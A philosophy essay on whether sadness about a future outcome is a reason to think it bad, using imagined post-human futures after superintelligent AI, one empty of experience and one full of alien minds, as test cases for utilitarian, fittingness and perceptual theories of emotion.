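# Whether sadness about an outcome is a reason to think it bad

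## What someone means by calling a future sad

Sadness is an emotion that people feel about something they take to be a loss or a misfortune. Most sadness is about the present or the past, such as a death or a friendship that ended, but people also feel sad about things that have not happened yet. In discussions of the long-term future, people often raise this feeling as an objection. Somebody describes a way the world might turn out, which philosophers call an outcome or a state of affairs when judging whether it is good or bad, and somebody else replies that it would be sad. The reply might only report the speaker's feeling without bearing on whether the outcome is bad, or it might give a reason to think the outcome bad, which anyone who favours that outcome would need to answer. It is hard to say in general which it does, because people can use the same words to make several quite different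 claims.

### Two futures

Two imagined futures will serve as test cases. In the first, the empty future, machines pursue some goal forever and nothing has any experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe something like it in *Losing the Future*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They imagine a region of space ten thousand light years in radius, ten thousand years from now, where Dyson shells (structures around a star that capture its energy) enclose every star and nobody is happy about any of it. The machines might be making as many tiny titanium cubes as they can. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are guessing that such a place would contain little or no consciousness.

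In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an "uninhabited society" that is technologically advanced and full of complex structures but has no conscious beings in it. The essay *Unpicking Extinction* makes the fair complaint that Bostrom does not seem to say what exactly would be bad about such a society, or for whom.

In the populated future, humans are gone and minds that feel live well by values very unlike ours. A forum post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suggests one possible population: conscious paperclip makers who get real satisfaction from making more paperclips. Plenty of people would not grieve over a future with strange inhabitants. Soares, in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, denies that the future is bright only if humans in particular are doing human things, and he would count a universe of odd minds having their own odd fun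 as a win. (He expects something much bleaker.)

Suppose that a woman today, Ruth, reads a description of each future and feels sad both times. We leave aside how the humans disappeared. If somebody killed them, the killing is ample cause for sadness whatever came afterwards, and it would distract from the question of what to think about the world that followed.

### Four claims in one sentence

When Ruth says "that would be sad", she might mean that the future would make people unhappy. This doesn't suit either of her examples very well. Nobody in the empty future feels anything, and the inhabitants of the populated one are doing fine, so the only unhappy people she can point to are those alive now who think about these futures. People also call futures sad without meaning that anyone would be unhappy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe galaxies packed with copies of the smallest brain able to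 feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible. Nobody there is unhappy, but they say this would probably be a tragedy compared with the richer future that could have existed.

Someone who calls a future sad might mean that her sadness is evidence that the future is bad, much as the smell of smoke is evidence of fire. On this reading, whether the future is bad does not depend on how she feels, and she would be mistaken if it were all right.

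Or Ruth might mean that the future lacks things she cares about. The populated future has, say, no human music and nobody who remembers her town. She thinks that caring about these things gives her a reason to want a different future and perhaps to work for one. Somebody who cares about neither might have no such reason, and Ruth need not think that person has overlooked anything.

Someone who calls a future sad could mean, most ambitiously, that sadness about it would be fitting. A feeling is fitting when its object merits it, as an admirable person merits admiration, whether or not anyone has the feeling and whether or not having it does any good. People who talk this way usually connect fit with badness, but they disagree about which explains which. Some accept the fitting-attitude theory of value, on which an outcome's being bad consists in its being fitting to have attitudes like sadness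 towards it. Others hold that the outcome's badness comes first and explains why sadness fits.

An outcome can be sad in one of these senses and not in the others, even in everyday cases. Suppose a council closes a village school with eleven pupils left and sends them to a larger school in the next town. Parents are upset for weeks, and some of the children cry on the last day. So the closing has made people unhappy, even if the children learn more at the new school and a year later nobody would undo the decision.

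A retired teacher feels sad about the council's plan to close the school where she taught for thirty years, before she can say what is wrong with it. Her sadness may well be a sign of something she has noticed, perhaps that the bus ride to another school will exhaust the youngest children. A tourist who reads the notice on the gate on a wet afternoon and feels just as sad gives the council no comparable sign. Even the teacher's sadness can mislead. If the council has arranged a quick route that she hasn't heard about, she had decent evidence that the ride would exhaust the children, but it won't, and the closing does not merit sadness for that reason.

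A man whose grandfather built the school plausibly has a reason to buy the bell when the council sells it, or to speak against the plan at the meeting, even if he agrees that the move is best for the children. He might not even be sad, since some people who care about a thing feel only stubborn.

Finally, sadness can fit an outcome even if nobody feels it. If the school was the only place where the farming families and the newcomers mixed, its closing may merit some sadness even if everyone in the village is too busy to feel any. A councillor or someone arguing with Ruth cannot tell which of these points to answer if they hear only that the closing is "sad".

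### Reasons to act, to believe and to feel

The claims also differ in what they are supposed to give a reason for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase for a reason, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. A reason can be outweighed by others. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, but one ought not to tell it if it will embarrass somebody and the embarrassment matters more, even though the joke is still funny. So even if Ruth's sadness were a reason against a future, that alone would not show that the future is bad on the whole or that anyone should prevent it.

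Confusingly, "reason" can also mean whatever explains why somebody did something, even if it doesn't count in favour of doing it. The same entry gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who brings in a sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That explains what she did, but it isn't a reason for her, as Chancellor, to do it. Similarly, sadness may explain why Ruth signs a petition, but people can agree on that and still disagree about whether anything counts in favour of her signing it.

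Reasons in the favouring sense can support beliefs and feelings as well as actions. *We have reason to think there are reasons for affective attitudes* (2024) gives the example of a film. Someone can have reasons to watch it, to believe that it will live up to the hype, and to be excited that it is coming out. A single fact can also favour responses of different kinds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that an election is coming may be a reason both to register to vote and to fear that things will get worse.

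The philosopher Barry Maguire denies that there are reasons to feel. He argues that the facts supporting an emotion do not combine and compete in the way that reasons for action do. On his view an emotion is either fitting or not, and talk of reasons adds a structure that isn't there. The film paper replies to him, and the dispute matters because several theories of value build on reasons to feel. But Maguire can still ask whether Ruth's sadness fits the empty future, though he won't describe the answer as a balance of reasons.

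The evidence claim concerns a reason to believe that the future is bad. The claim about caring concerns a reason to act, or at least to want something. The fittingness claim is mainly about feeling, although anyone who links a future's badness to whether sadness about it is fitting will also draw a conclusion about what to believe. If the future would make people unhappy, that may be a reason to prevent it, provided that the unhappiness counts as a harm.

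The phrase "sadness is a reason" is also ambiguous. The reason could be the fact that Ruth is sad *about*, for instance that nothing in the empty future has any experience, or it could be the fact that she *is* sad. These are reasons for different things. Sadness is unpleasant, so the fact that she is sad gives her some reason to relieve it, as a headache gives her a reason to stay home from a party. Ringing a friend might relieve her sadness without changing the far future. Getting from the fact that she is sad to a conclusion about the future takes a further step, which people who call a future sad seldom state.

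### What the sadness is about

For any of this to apply, Ruth's sadness has to be about the future. Philosophers distinguish emotions, which have an object, from moods, which seem not to. *Emotions, moods, and intentionality* tests for the difference by asking what the person's emotion is of or about. Someone who is sad about England's poor performance in the World Cup can answer at once, while someone who is just low cannot answer or can only say "everything".

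The object of a feeling, meaning what it is about, can differ from its cause. In Dub's handbook chapter *Emotions*, a newspaper article about nuclear stockpiles leaves him afraid of global war, not of newspapers. Moods have causes too (losing a job can bring on depression), and they can turn into emotions that do have objects. For example, a grumpy driver becomes angry at the slow drivers ahead. The grumpiness isn't directed at them, but without it the driver might not have become angry.

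This matters for Ruth because a low mood can easily settle on a description of the far future. If she reads about the empty future in the week after a funeral, she may be sad about the funeral, or about nothing in particular, and the machines may only be what she happened to be reading about. The line between moods and emotions is not perfectly sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) reports Peter Goldie's view that moods do have an object, the whole world. Even if he is right, such a mood would not single out the empty future as worse than any other outcome, and an objection to that future would have to.

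When someone's sadness about a future is about something in particular, that may not be the thing they judge to be bad. A parent writing in *Feelings about the end of the world* says that, on reflection, the risk from AI is bad because it could wipe out value across the universe for trillions of years, but that the feelings very often centre on one son. There is nothing wrong with such feelings, but they are a response to the danger to a child, and we can't simply infer from their strength how bad it would be for distant galaxies to stay empty. Ruth's sadness about the populated future could likewise be about her grandchildren's line ending, the music, or the creatures who will live there, and only in the last case is it about how things go for those creatures. Someone else might miss other things. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* discusses whether AI successors would be conscious,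 be distinct individuals, and have art, philosophy and curiosity. The populated future contains consciousness by definition, so anyone who is sad because they think consciousness is missing has misread the example.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion distinguishes the particular thing an emotion is about from its formal object, the property a person implicitly ascribes to that thing by having the emotion. Someone who fears a thing ascribes danger to it, and according to the entry's list, someone who is sad about a thing ascribes loss to it. This is why people can defend an emotion in a way they cannot defend the taste of chocolate or a back pain. If someone asks Ruth why she is sad, she can point to something lost, and others can dispute whether it is a loss.

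But to see something as a loss is already to see it as bad in some way, so Ruth's sadness seems to include the judgment it was supposed to support. This raises the question of whether she feels sad because she judged the future bad, or the reverse. Philosophers have disagreed about the general form of this question since the eighteenth century.

### Feeling first, or reason first

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) retells a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A French handyman, J., spends a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows. The neighbour and his wife eat lunch in front of him and offer him nothing. J. takes no payment for the work, which is worth over six hundred euros. Some days later the neighbour suggests that they take a scuba course together. J. says he would love to but can't afford the 150 euros, and the neighbour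 goes alone. Most readers feel some irritation with the neighbour and also think that he behaved badly, and sentimentalists hold that the feeling comes first.

They can mean several things by that: that feelings explain why people make moral judgements, that the judgements partly consist of feelings, that moral facts themselves depend on how people respond, or that feelings are how people come to know what is right. What unites the tradition, as Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, puts it, is that human reactions are fundamental, with no need for a moral reality beyond the natural world. Its best-known argument is David Hume's. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Reasonable preferences*, a set of lecture notes, summarise it as follows: moral views move people to act; reason only finds things true or false, and no such finding moves anyone by itself; so morals do not come from reason. (Hume drew the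 startling conclusion that no preference, however destructive, is contrary to reason, taken on its own.)

Hume held that people have to reason carefully about the facts before the right sentiment can arise, and that they correct their first reactions for bias towards people close to them. A sentimentalist like Hume would ask whether Ruth would still be sad about the future once she understood it properly and stopped seeing it only from her own point of view.

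In *Reid's Ethics*, Cuneo lists Samuel Clarke, William Wollaston and Richard Price among the opposing rationalists, who hold that reason is the basis of morality and that people grasp moral truths by using it. Applied to feelings, this view implies that a feeling needs a reason and cannot itself be one. Someone asked to defend their irritation with the neighbour will mention the lunch and the six hundred euros, not the irritation. The irritation would be groundless without those facts, and it adds nothing to the case once they are given. A rationalist will therefore ask Ruth what makes the future worth being sad over, and will weigh her answer but not her sadness.

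Sentimentalists have a good reply. They can say that the facts about lunch and money do not amount to "he behaved badly" until somebody minds. Rationalists deny that there is a gap between the facts and the judgement, or say that reasoning fills it. The psychological evidence has not settled the matter. Joshua May argued in 2018 that emotions with an unrelated source, such as disgust at a foul smell, have only minor effects on people's moral judgements, while the judgements do respond to things like whether an act was intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on sentimentalism answers that sentimentalists have always based their case on feelings about the thing being judged, not on unrelated feelings. Ruth's sadness, if it passes the test above, is a feeling about the thing being judged.

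Settling whether the rationalists are right would not settle whether Ruth is, because the sentimentalist theses are logically independent of one another. A rationalist about what makes outcomes bad can still treat sadness as a useful sign of badness, as the council might treat the old teacher's. And a sentimentalist can dismiss a particular sadness as a mood, or as partiality that Ruth has failed to correct. On either view, people judging an outcome that strikes someone as sad have to ask what the sadness is about, and whether any unhappiness the outcome causes makes it worse. They also have to ask whether the sadness is evidence that the outcome is bad, how far to trust it, and whether caring about what the outcome lacks is enough to give a reason. Finally, they have to ask whether sadness about the outcome would be fitting, and for whom.

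## Whether the unhappiness itself makes an outcome worse

The simplest reason to count Ruth's sadness against a future is that being sad hurts, and nearly everyone agrees that pain is bad for the person in pain. On this welfare reading, it doesn't matter whether she has understood the future correctly, because sadness caused by a misprint hurts as much as sadness caused by the right figures.

Utilitarians have the clearest account of how to count the unhappiness itself. In the first half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defends act-utilitarianism, roughly the view that whether an action is right depends only on its total effect on the welfare of all human beings, or perhaps of all beings that can feel. On the simplest view of welfare, hedonism, only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad. Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) explains that a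 hedonist measures each pain by its intensity and duration, then adds up everyone's pains.

Suppose that 8 billion people learn that the populated future is coming, and that the news costs each of them 0.001 of a year of well-being, or a little under nine hours. (All the numbers here are invented.) The loss is 8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8 million years. That is as much well-being as 100,000 people get from eighty good years each, so a utilitarian can't wave it away. But suppose also that 10 billion inhabitants of that future will each live a hundred good years, and that otherwise nobody would live then at all. The gain is 1 trillion years, which is 125,000 times the loss. Even if the future had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning out so well, and would otherwise be worth nothing, the expected gain would be a billion years. (Anyone who denies that creating happy people is a gain can substitute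 a benefit to people who will exist anyway.)

The sadness would outweigh a gain of only 5 million years. So on the welfare reading, the sadness is a reason against the future, but usually a weak one when the stakes are large. Some hedonists hold that a pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. But even counting the sadness ten times over brings the loss to 80 million years, which is still very little compared with a trillion. Hurka also describes a view that gives extra weight to the most intense pains, but nine hours of mild gloom would get little of it.

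This entry in the total is odd, though, because the news about the future makes people sad whether or not that future arrives. If everybody expected the populated future and it never arrived, they would still lose their 8 million years. If it arrived unforeseen, or if nobody was left to feel anything, there would be no such loss.

A utilitarian who isn't a hedonist might instead locate the harm in frustrated desires. On a desire theory, a person's life goes well when they get what they want, whether or not they find out. Hurka imagines someone who wants his co-workers' respect and happily believes he has it, while they ridicule him behind his back. Desire theorists can say that the ridicule is bad for him, but hedonists can't. Perhaps the populated future harms Ruth by frustrating her wish that human music should last, even if she never hears about it. But most desire theorists count only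 desires about the person's own life. Otherwise someone who wants there to be life on Mars would be better off if there were some, even if they never found out. Ruth's wish about music thousands of years from now seems similar, so frustrating it may not harm her.

### What a pill would leave behind

Suppose somebody invents a harmless pill that removes all the sadness about an outcome and changes nothing else. If people would still object to the outcome even if everyone took the pill, they were not objecting to the unhappiness. They should answer before taking the pill themselves, because afterwards they might no longer be able to tell what bothered them.

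In the case of the village school, if the children will learn more at the new school and the parents' only complaint is some miserable weeks, a pill that prevents the misery answers the complaint. Ruth would probably not say the same about the empty future, because the machines would still be making titanium cubes with nobody there to enjoy anything. She might even find it worse that people were cheerful about it. In some cases the pill will weaken her objection without removing it, which means the unhappiness was part of the objection.

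One of several replies open to a hedonist is that Ruth's remaining objection to the empty future is still about happiness, because the pill doesn't make up for the happiness that could have existed there. This reply works for the empty future but not for the populated one, whose inhabitants are doing fine. In that case, the hedonist has to say that once everyone has taken the pill, nothing is left to object to, provided no happier future was available.

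The hedonist can also question the intuition. Sadness makes people look after things, so a real pill against it would do a lot of damage, and people may find it hard to believe in a harmless one. This is a reasonable worry about how much to trust Ruth's verdict, but it doesn't change what her verdict is about. The pill test shows what she objects to, but not whether it matters. A hedonist can accept the result and reply that it doesn't matter, much as hedonists do with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give people the pleasure of any activity without the activity. Hurka reports that Nozick and others find a life on the machine repellent, but hedonists who are willing to plug in will not mind the pill either.

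### George, Jim and the charge of squeamishness

Bernard Williams wrote "A critique of utilitarianism", the other half of his book with Smart. He used two cases to argue that including such feelings in the total at all misdescribes them.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife's job is straining the family and harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who will advance it faster.

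Jim walks into the square of a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians, picked at random, to discourage protest. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let Jim shoot one of them himself. If he accepts, the others go free. If he declines, a soldier will kill all twenty. The prisoners are begging him to accept.

Williams took utilitarianism to imply that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and that both answers are obvious. He doubted that George should take the job. He allowed that Jim might be right to shoot, but didn't think this was obvious.

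A utilitarian who shares these doubts might accommodate them by counting how terrible George and Jim would feel afterwards. Williams thought this would not help. If Jim feels terrible because he believes he has done wrong, but he has done right according to the rest of the calculation, then on the utilitarian view his feeling rests on a mistake. Even if it counts, it is one man's misery weighed against nineteen lives. The utilitarian will more naturally accuse Jim of squeamishness, since letting nineteen more people die to spare himself a horrible memory would be self-indulgent.

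Williams admitted that this accusation is powerful. He answered that it invites Jim to regard his feelings "just as unpleasant experiences", when to Jim they express the thought that killing this man would be wrong. That thought may be mistaken, but its unpleasantness doesn't show whether it is. If Jim does come to see his feelings as the utilitarian sees them, they will count for almost nothing, but by then he has already changed his mind and the accusation is no longer needed to persuade him. Williams also thought that people's moral relation to the world consists partly in such feelings, so someone who treats them as happenings outside his moral self has lost his integrity in the most literal sense.

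I think the utilitarian should concede that Jim's horror may well express a judgement, but argue that the judgement is wrong because nineteen people's lives count against it. Williams agreed that one may ask Jim whether he is right. Smart is in a slightly awkward position, because he held that ultimate moral principles express attitudes, and he based utilitarianism on one such attitude, a generalized benevolence towards everybody. He therefore needs to explain why benevolence sets the standard while Jim's horror is only one of the things judged by it. He would presumably answer that benevolence is surely present in any group worth discussing ethics with, which he can't say of more particular scruples.

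Suppose an official tells Ruth that the government has noted her sadness and counted it as nine hours. She could fairly complain that he had missed her point. Williams's worry about integrity applies less directly to her, because it concerns what people themselves do, and nobody is asking Ruth to do anything. She would be more like George if her job were building the machines.

### Feelings about other people's lives

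Williams had another case, which gives a utilitarian some reason to disregard certain feelings altogether. A society contains a small racial minority that does no particular harm. The majority are so prejudiced that just knowing the minority is there makes them very uncomfortable. If the majority are numerous and uncomfortable enough, total happiness could be higher if the minority were removed. Williams suggested that a utilitarian who wants to avoid endorsing the removal should give no weight to pains that people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

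That rule would also exclude much of the sadness in the example above. Suppose the gain from the populated future is 5 million years, and people are sad because they think that future is bad overall. Leaving their sadness out, the future is a gain, so by utilitarian standards they are wrong about it. Their 8 million years of sadness are therefore not counted and can't outweigh the gain. The rule might still count the sadness of the parents at the village school, since a person can cry at a leaving ceremony without thinking that the school should stay open.

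The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a related worry about preferences in a 1976 article on law-school admissions in The New York Review of Books. He distinguished personal preferences, about what we ourselves get to enjoy, from external preferences, about what other people should get. To put my own numbers on one of his examples, suppose a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. Five hundred people want to go to the theatre and four hundred want to swim, all equally keenly, so the theatre wins. Now add two hundred people who would use neither but want the pool because they admire athletes. If their preferences count, the pool wins by six hundred to five hundred. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from both his own preference and somebody else's preference on his behalf. In a worse case, healthy racists want scarce medicine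 to go to white patients. If officials count that preference, black patients lose out because others think less of them. Dworkin concluded that utilitarians should not count external preferences at all.

Much of what Ruth wants for the populated future is external in this sense. She would like its inhabitants to live by other values, and they might reasonably ask why her taste in lives should count against theirs. She can still argue that their lives lack something valuable. Dworkin allowed for such "ideal" arguments, for example that a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality. The worry is only about adding up the people who agree with her. It hardly applies to the empty future, which has no inhabitants to treat unfairly.

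Dworkin's proposal may exclude too much. Michael Winger, a lawyer who wrote to the magazine in reply, objected that arguments for a welfare programme or any form of charity must also depend on external preferences. I don't think they must, because poor people have personal preferences for food and housing, and ideal arguments can support these policies too. It is harder to tell whether anyone can separate personal from external preferences. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's entry *Preference* mentions critics who doubt it, and Dworkin himself said that the two kinds are sometimes impossible to disentangle, as when a white student's wish for white classmates depends on contempt for black people. Ruth's wish that somebody should remember her town is partly about strangers and partly about her own life. But her sadness is an experience of her own, so a utilitarian could refuse to count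 what she wants for other people and still count how bad she feels about it.

### Sorrow as a good thing

So far, sadness has counted against an outcome, if it has counted at all. Some philosophers think it can also make an outcome better. G. E. Moore argued in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that pity for undeserved suffering is admirable in itself. Such pity involves being aware of something bad, but Moore held that a whole can contain something bad and still be a great good. The pity must also have the right object. Moore didn't expect his readers to admire someone who was filled with pity for another person's happiness in admiring something worthy.

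Hurka has developed this into a general theory. One of its principles, as worded in Um (2023), is "If x is intrinsically evil, hating x for itself is intrinsically good." Hating x includes being pained by it. Hurka gives the example of a torturer who enjoys his victim's pain. Hedonism implies that this situation is better than one in which the torturer is pained by it, because it contains more pleasure. Hurka thinks it is plainly worse.

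Hurka has another argument that doesn't involve a torturer. A review of his book *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two equally pleasant worlds. People in one are benevolent and enjoy being so. People in the other are not, but warmer weather and less disease exactly make up the difference in pleasure. A hedonist must call the worlds equally good, but Hurka suggests that most of us would choose to create the benevolent one.

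If this is right, sadness could improve an outcome. Say that a disaster is bad to the extent of 100 and that people's sorrow about it hurts them to the extent of 5. If their sorrow is also worth 8 as compassion, the total is −97, and a pill that removed the sorrow and the compassion with it would make things worse, at −100. If the compassion is worth only 2, the total is −103 and the pill would be an improvement. The principle alone doesn't say which. (Anyone who accepts it had better add that sorrow is worth less than the evil it responds to is bad, or it might be worth arranging disasters for people to mourn.)

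This is a strange result for someone who meant "that would be sad" as an objection, because her sadness makes the outcome less bad.

A critic may also doubt that having the right feeling is good in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* discusses the view that whenever a response is fitting, it is valuable to have it, and asks whether it is really valuable to be disgusted by the disgusting, to envy the enviable or to be bored by the boring. It is hard to see what good the boredom does. But Hurka's principle covers only attitudes to things that are good or evil, and a dull lecture need not be evil, so he can let the boredom go. What he can't then say is that sorrow is good simply because it fits. He needs something more particular about it, perhaps that it is a way of caring about whoever has been hurt. (Even then, the value of feeling sorrow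 would be the wrong kind of reason for thinking its object bad.)

Even if sorrow makes the world better, it may not make the mourner's life better. Hooker (2024) argues in *Fittingness and well-being* that it doesn't. He imagines a woman, Cocoa, whose sister died of breast cancer in her twenties and who is deeply sad about innocent people being killed in a war. Her grief and sadness are fitting, but her life seems worse for her than a life as similar as possible without them, because they hurt.

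Hooker supports this with a second comparison. Yungsuk hears that distant cousins are suffering in a country that nobody can leave or contact, and he grieves. In one version the report is true, so his grief is fitting, and in the other it is false, so his grief is not. The grief has the same intensity, duration and effects in both. If it were itself a benefit for grief to be fitting, Yungsuk would be better off in the version where the report is true. Hooker grants that Yungsuk knows something more in that version, but otherwise can't see that his life goes any better.

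I find this convincing about well-being, but it doesn't refute Moore's claim, which was about what is good in itself, not what is good for the person who has it. A world in which somebody grieves for Yungsuk's cousins could be better than one in which nobody does, even though the grieving makes Yungsuk worse off. Hooker also leaves open an argument that would connect the two kinds of good. If virtue is part of well-being, and virtue involves negative emotions such as indignation when they fit their objects, then having those emotions is part of something that benefits a person. He says that those who reject the conclusion might try to reject one of the premises, but he doesn't say which.

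Ruth could accept both premises and have no more reason to think the populated future bad. Her sorrow about it would be virtuous only if something about that future were bad, and she would have to establish that first.

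## Whether sadness is evidence that an outcome is bad

If sadness is evidence, Ruth's sadness helps to show that the populated future is bad, so she doesn't have to show this first for her sadness to count. She reads the description, feels sad, and takes her sadness as a sign that something is wrong with that future. Many philosophers have defended the idea that feelings can be evidence in this way, and they usually compare feelings with sight.

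### Seeing a future as a loss

According to the perceptual theory of emotion, having an emotion means experiencing something as good or bad in a particular way. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, holds that when we fear a dog we experience it as fearsome, much as we see a poppy as blue. She works mainly with fear, disgust and admiration, but the theory extends naturally to sadness. If Ruth is sad about the empty future, she would be experiencing it as a loss, and this would give her some justification for believing that it is one.

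The justification is supposed to be "prima facie", meaning that something else could defeat it, and "immediate", meaning that it doesn't depend on having justification for believing anything else (Brogaard and Chudnoff 2016). Döring's *Seeing What to Do* likewise treats emotions as perceptions that can justify judgements without inference. So Ruth would not have to reason that she is sad, that her sadness usually turns out to be right, and that the future is therefore probably bad, just as people who see a poppy don't first check how often they have been right about poppies.

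Tappolet's main argument is a list of similarities between emotions and perceptual experiences. Seeing blue and being afraid each feel a certain way, and nobody can decide to do either. Both are usually responses to the world, and both can be mistaken, which is why we criticise a person's fear of a harmless spider. Both can also persist when the person knows better. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length, and someone watching an angry tiger may stay frightened despite the iron bars in front of it. Both also come in degrees that can match their objects. Intense fear suits a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. If sadness is similar, intense sadness presents a future as a great loss, and could be wrong about the size of a real loss.

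Tappolet also admits many differences between emotion and perception. We have no sense organ for value. An emotion needs a "cognitive base", another state that supplies its object, so Ruth has to read about the empty future or imagine it before she can be sad about it. Feelings also depend on people's plans, moods and upbringing far more than sight does. Someone planning a hike may fear the rain that a gardener is hoping for. We also call it irrational to keep fearing a dog we know is safe, but not to keep seeing a stick in water as bent. Tappolet thinks this is because people can retrain their emotional dispositions over time but can do very little about how sticks look.

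She replies that these differences separate emotions from *sensory* experience, which is only one kind of perception. People perceive the position of their own limbs without using anything much like an eye or an ear. Yip (2025), in *Honing the Haptics of the Heart*, suggests that touch is a better comparison than sight, because in touch we learn about a thing through the way it affects us. Sadness seems closer to that. Tappolet doesn't mind if others prefer to call emotions "quasi-perceptions". The word matters little here, because Ruth needs to know whether sadness can support a belief the way sight can.

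### The question "why are you sad?"

If someone asks a man why he thinks there is a poppy in the field, he can normally settle the matter by saying that he can see it. If someone asks Ruth why she thinks the empty future is bad, "because I'm sad about it" settles nothing, and the obvious next question is why she is sad. This suggests an argument that her sadness is superfluous:

1. It makes sense to ask people why they are sad about an outcome.
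2. A good answer cites facts about the outcome, such as that nothing in it has any experience.
3. Those facts support the judgement that the outcome is bad, whether or not anyone is sad.
4. So people who already have the facts, and see what they show, gain no further support from being sad.
5. So sadness is not evidence that the outcome is bad.

Michael Brady is the best-known defender of this objection. Monteleone explains it with the example of a lion in a review of Brady's 2013 book, *Emotional Insight*. Fear may lead someone to believe that the lion is dangerous, but once he has noticed its teeth and claws, his fear adds no justification for that belief. Brady concludes that emotions are only "stand-ins or surrogates" for genuine reasons. He still thinks they are valuable, because they draw our attention to their object and keep it there, which prompts us to look for the genuine reasons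 and so to understand why the thing is dangerous or sad.

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. Someone who can see a house burning learns nothing more from the smell of smoke, but the smell is still evidence of fire for a neighbour who can't see the flames. The lion case doesn't establish Brady's stronger conclusion that the feeling itself is never even weak evidence.

Defenders of the perceptual theory have also questioned the contrast with sight. Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, describes a gold prospector who wants gold so badly that a yellowish pebble looks to him like a nugget. It would be natural to ask him why it looks like gold. *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion* argues more generally that sensory experiences, like emotions, can be assessed by reasons in a derivative way. This makes the contrast less sharp, but Ruth still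 owes an explanation, which someone who sees a poppy in good light usually doesn't.

Mitchell (2017), in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, sets out Brady's second argument before replying to it. If sadness about a future justified Ruth in believing it bad, and its badness justified her in being sad, then her sadness would justify itself. Cowan denies this. A judge can sentence other people but not herself, and an emotion might similarly justify a belief without justifying itself. Any support the belief gives the emotion came from the emotion in the first place. This seems right, but it means that Ruth can't become more confident by using her belief to support her sadness and then using her sadness to support her belief again.

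Monteleone raises a different worry about Brady's view, that emotions don't always set off an honest search for reasons. A dangerous driver who gets angry when somebody honks at him will easily find fault with the other driver, without trying to understand the near-accident. Ruth's sadness might likewise lead her to list everything regrettable about the populated future and leave out the rest. That list would be a poor guide to whether the future is bad, even if everything on it were true.

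### Whether the loss has to appear first

Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, thinks the perceptual theory gets the order wrong. We fear a tiger *because* it appears dangerous. Its sharp teeth are also a reason to fear it, but only because they make it dangerous. If fear simply were the experience of the tiger as dangerous, our reason for having that experience could only be the teeth, not the danger. Massin therefore holds that something other than fear, perhaps a perception or a belief, presents the tiger as dangerous, and that fear is a reaction to that danger. Kevin Mulligan and Jean Moritz Müller had already revived this kind of view, which goes back to early phenomenologists such as Adolf Reinach.

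Reinach observed that two men can feel the meanness of an action equally clearly and react differently. Someone in a gloomy mood may grasp that a piece of music is beautiful and remain unmoved. On this view, Ruth is sad because the empty future already appears to her to be a loss, so she doesn't discover the loss by becoming sad. This strengthens the superfluity objection, since it applies even before she can list any facts.

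Ruth's sadness can still be useful to other people. If people can be sad only about things that appear bad to them, then anyone who notices her sadness learns that the future appears bad to her. They learn less from a person who isn't sad, because that person may have seen the loss clearly and felt nothing.

Mitchell thinks the evaluation is part of the emotion rather than something that comes before it. Ruth would probably struggle to settle this by looking inward, since the impression of loss and the feeling may well seem to arrive together. But she doesn't need to settle it, because on both views she has an impression that something is a loss, and people can ask how strong that impression is as evidence.

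### Having a reason, and not yet having the words

Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model* (*Ratio*), answers the charge that emotions are mere proxies by distinguishing the reasons there are from the reasons somebody possesses. Ice on the road ahead is a reason for any driver to slow down, but a driver who hasn't noticed the ice doesn't possess that reason. Possessing a reason may take more than having heard the relevant fact. A bored student can read that nothing in the empty future has any experience and repeat it correctly in an exam without it ever affecting what he thinks of that future. Ruth is saddened when she reads the same sentence, and she may possess a reason that the student doesn't.

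Vahid argues that the same event can have a thinner and a thicker description. Applied to Ruth, the thinner description is that she became sad, and the thicker one is that she came to possess a reason for thinking the future bad. If so, being sad is how she has the fact as a reason, and we needn't choose between the fact and the sadness. This is a good answer to Brady's claim that emotions are only stand-ins. But it doesn't give Ruth an extra reason, because an event with two descriptions is still one event. A calmer reader who sees exactly why the missing experience matters also seems to possess the same reason without being sad.

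In a related reply, Cowan imagines James, who tells colleagues at a Christmas party some intimate details about his partner and is then overcome with guilt. The guilt rests on James's belief about what he said, and it would justify nothing if that belief were unjustified. But that belief doesn't include the judgement that he did wrong. Cowan argues that the guilt can justify this judgement, even if James has no other justified moral premise that supports it.

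This matters for step 4 of the objection, because someone can know the facts without having weighed them. Ruth might know everything about the titanium cubes and still be working out whether the outcome is bad. If Cowan is right, her sadness can legitimately help her do that. He concedes that a judgement without any feeling might help in the same way, so he may not have shown that emotions are special. Sadness can't help if Ruth has the facts wrong, though, so she should correct any misreading first and see whether she is still sad.

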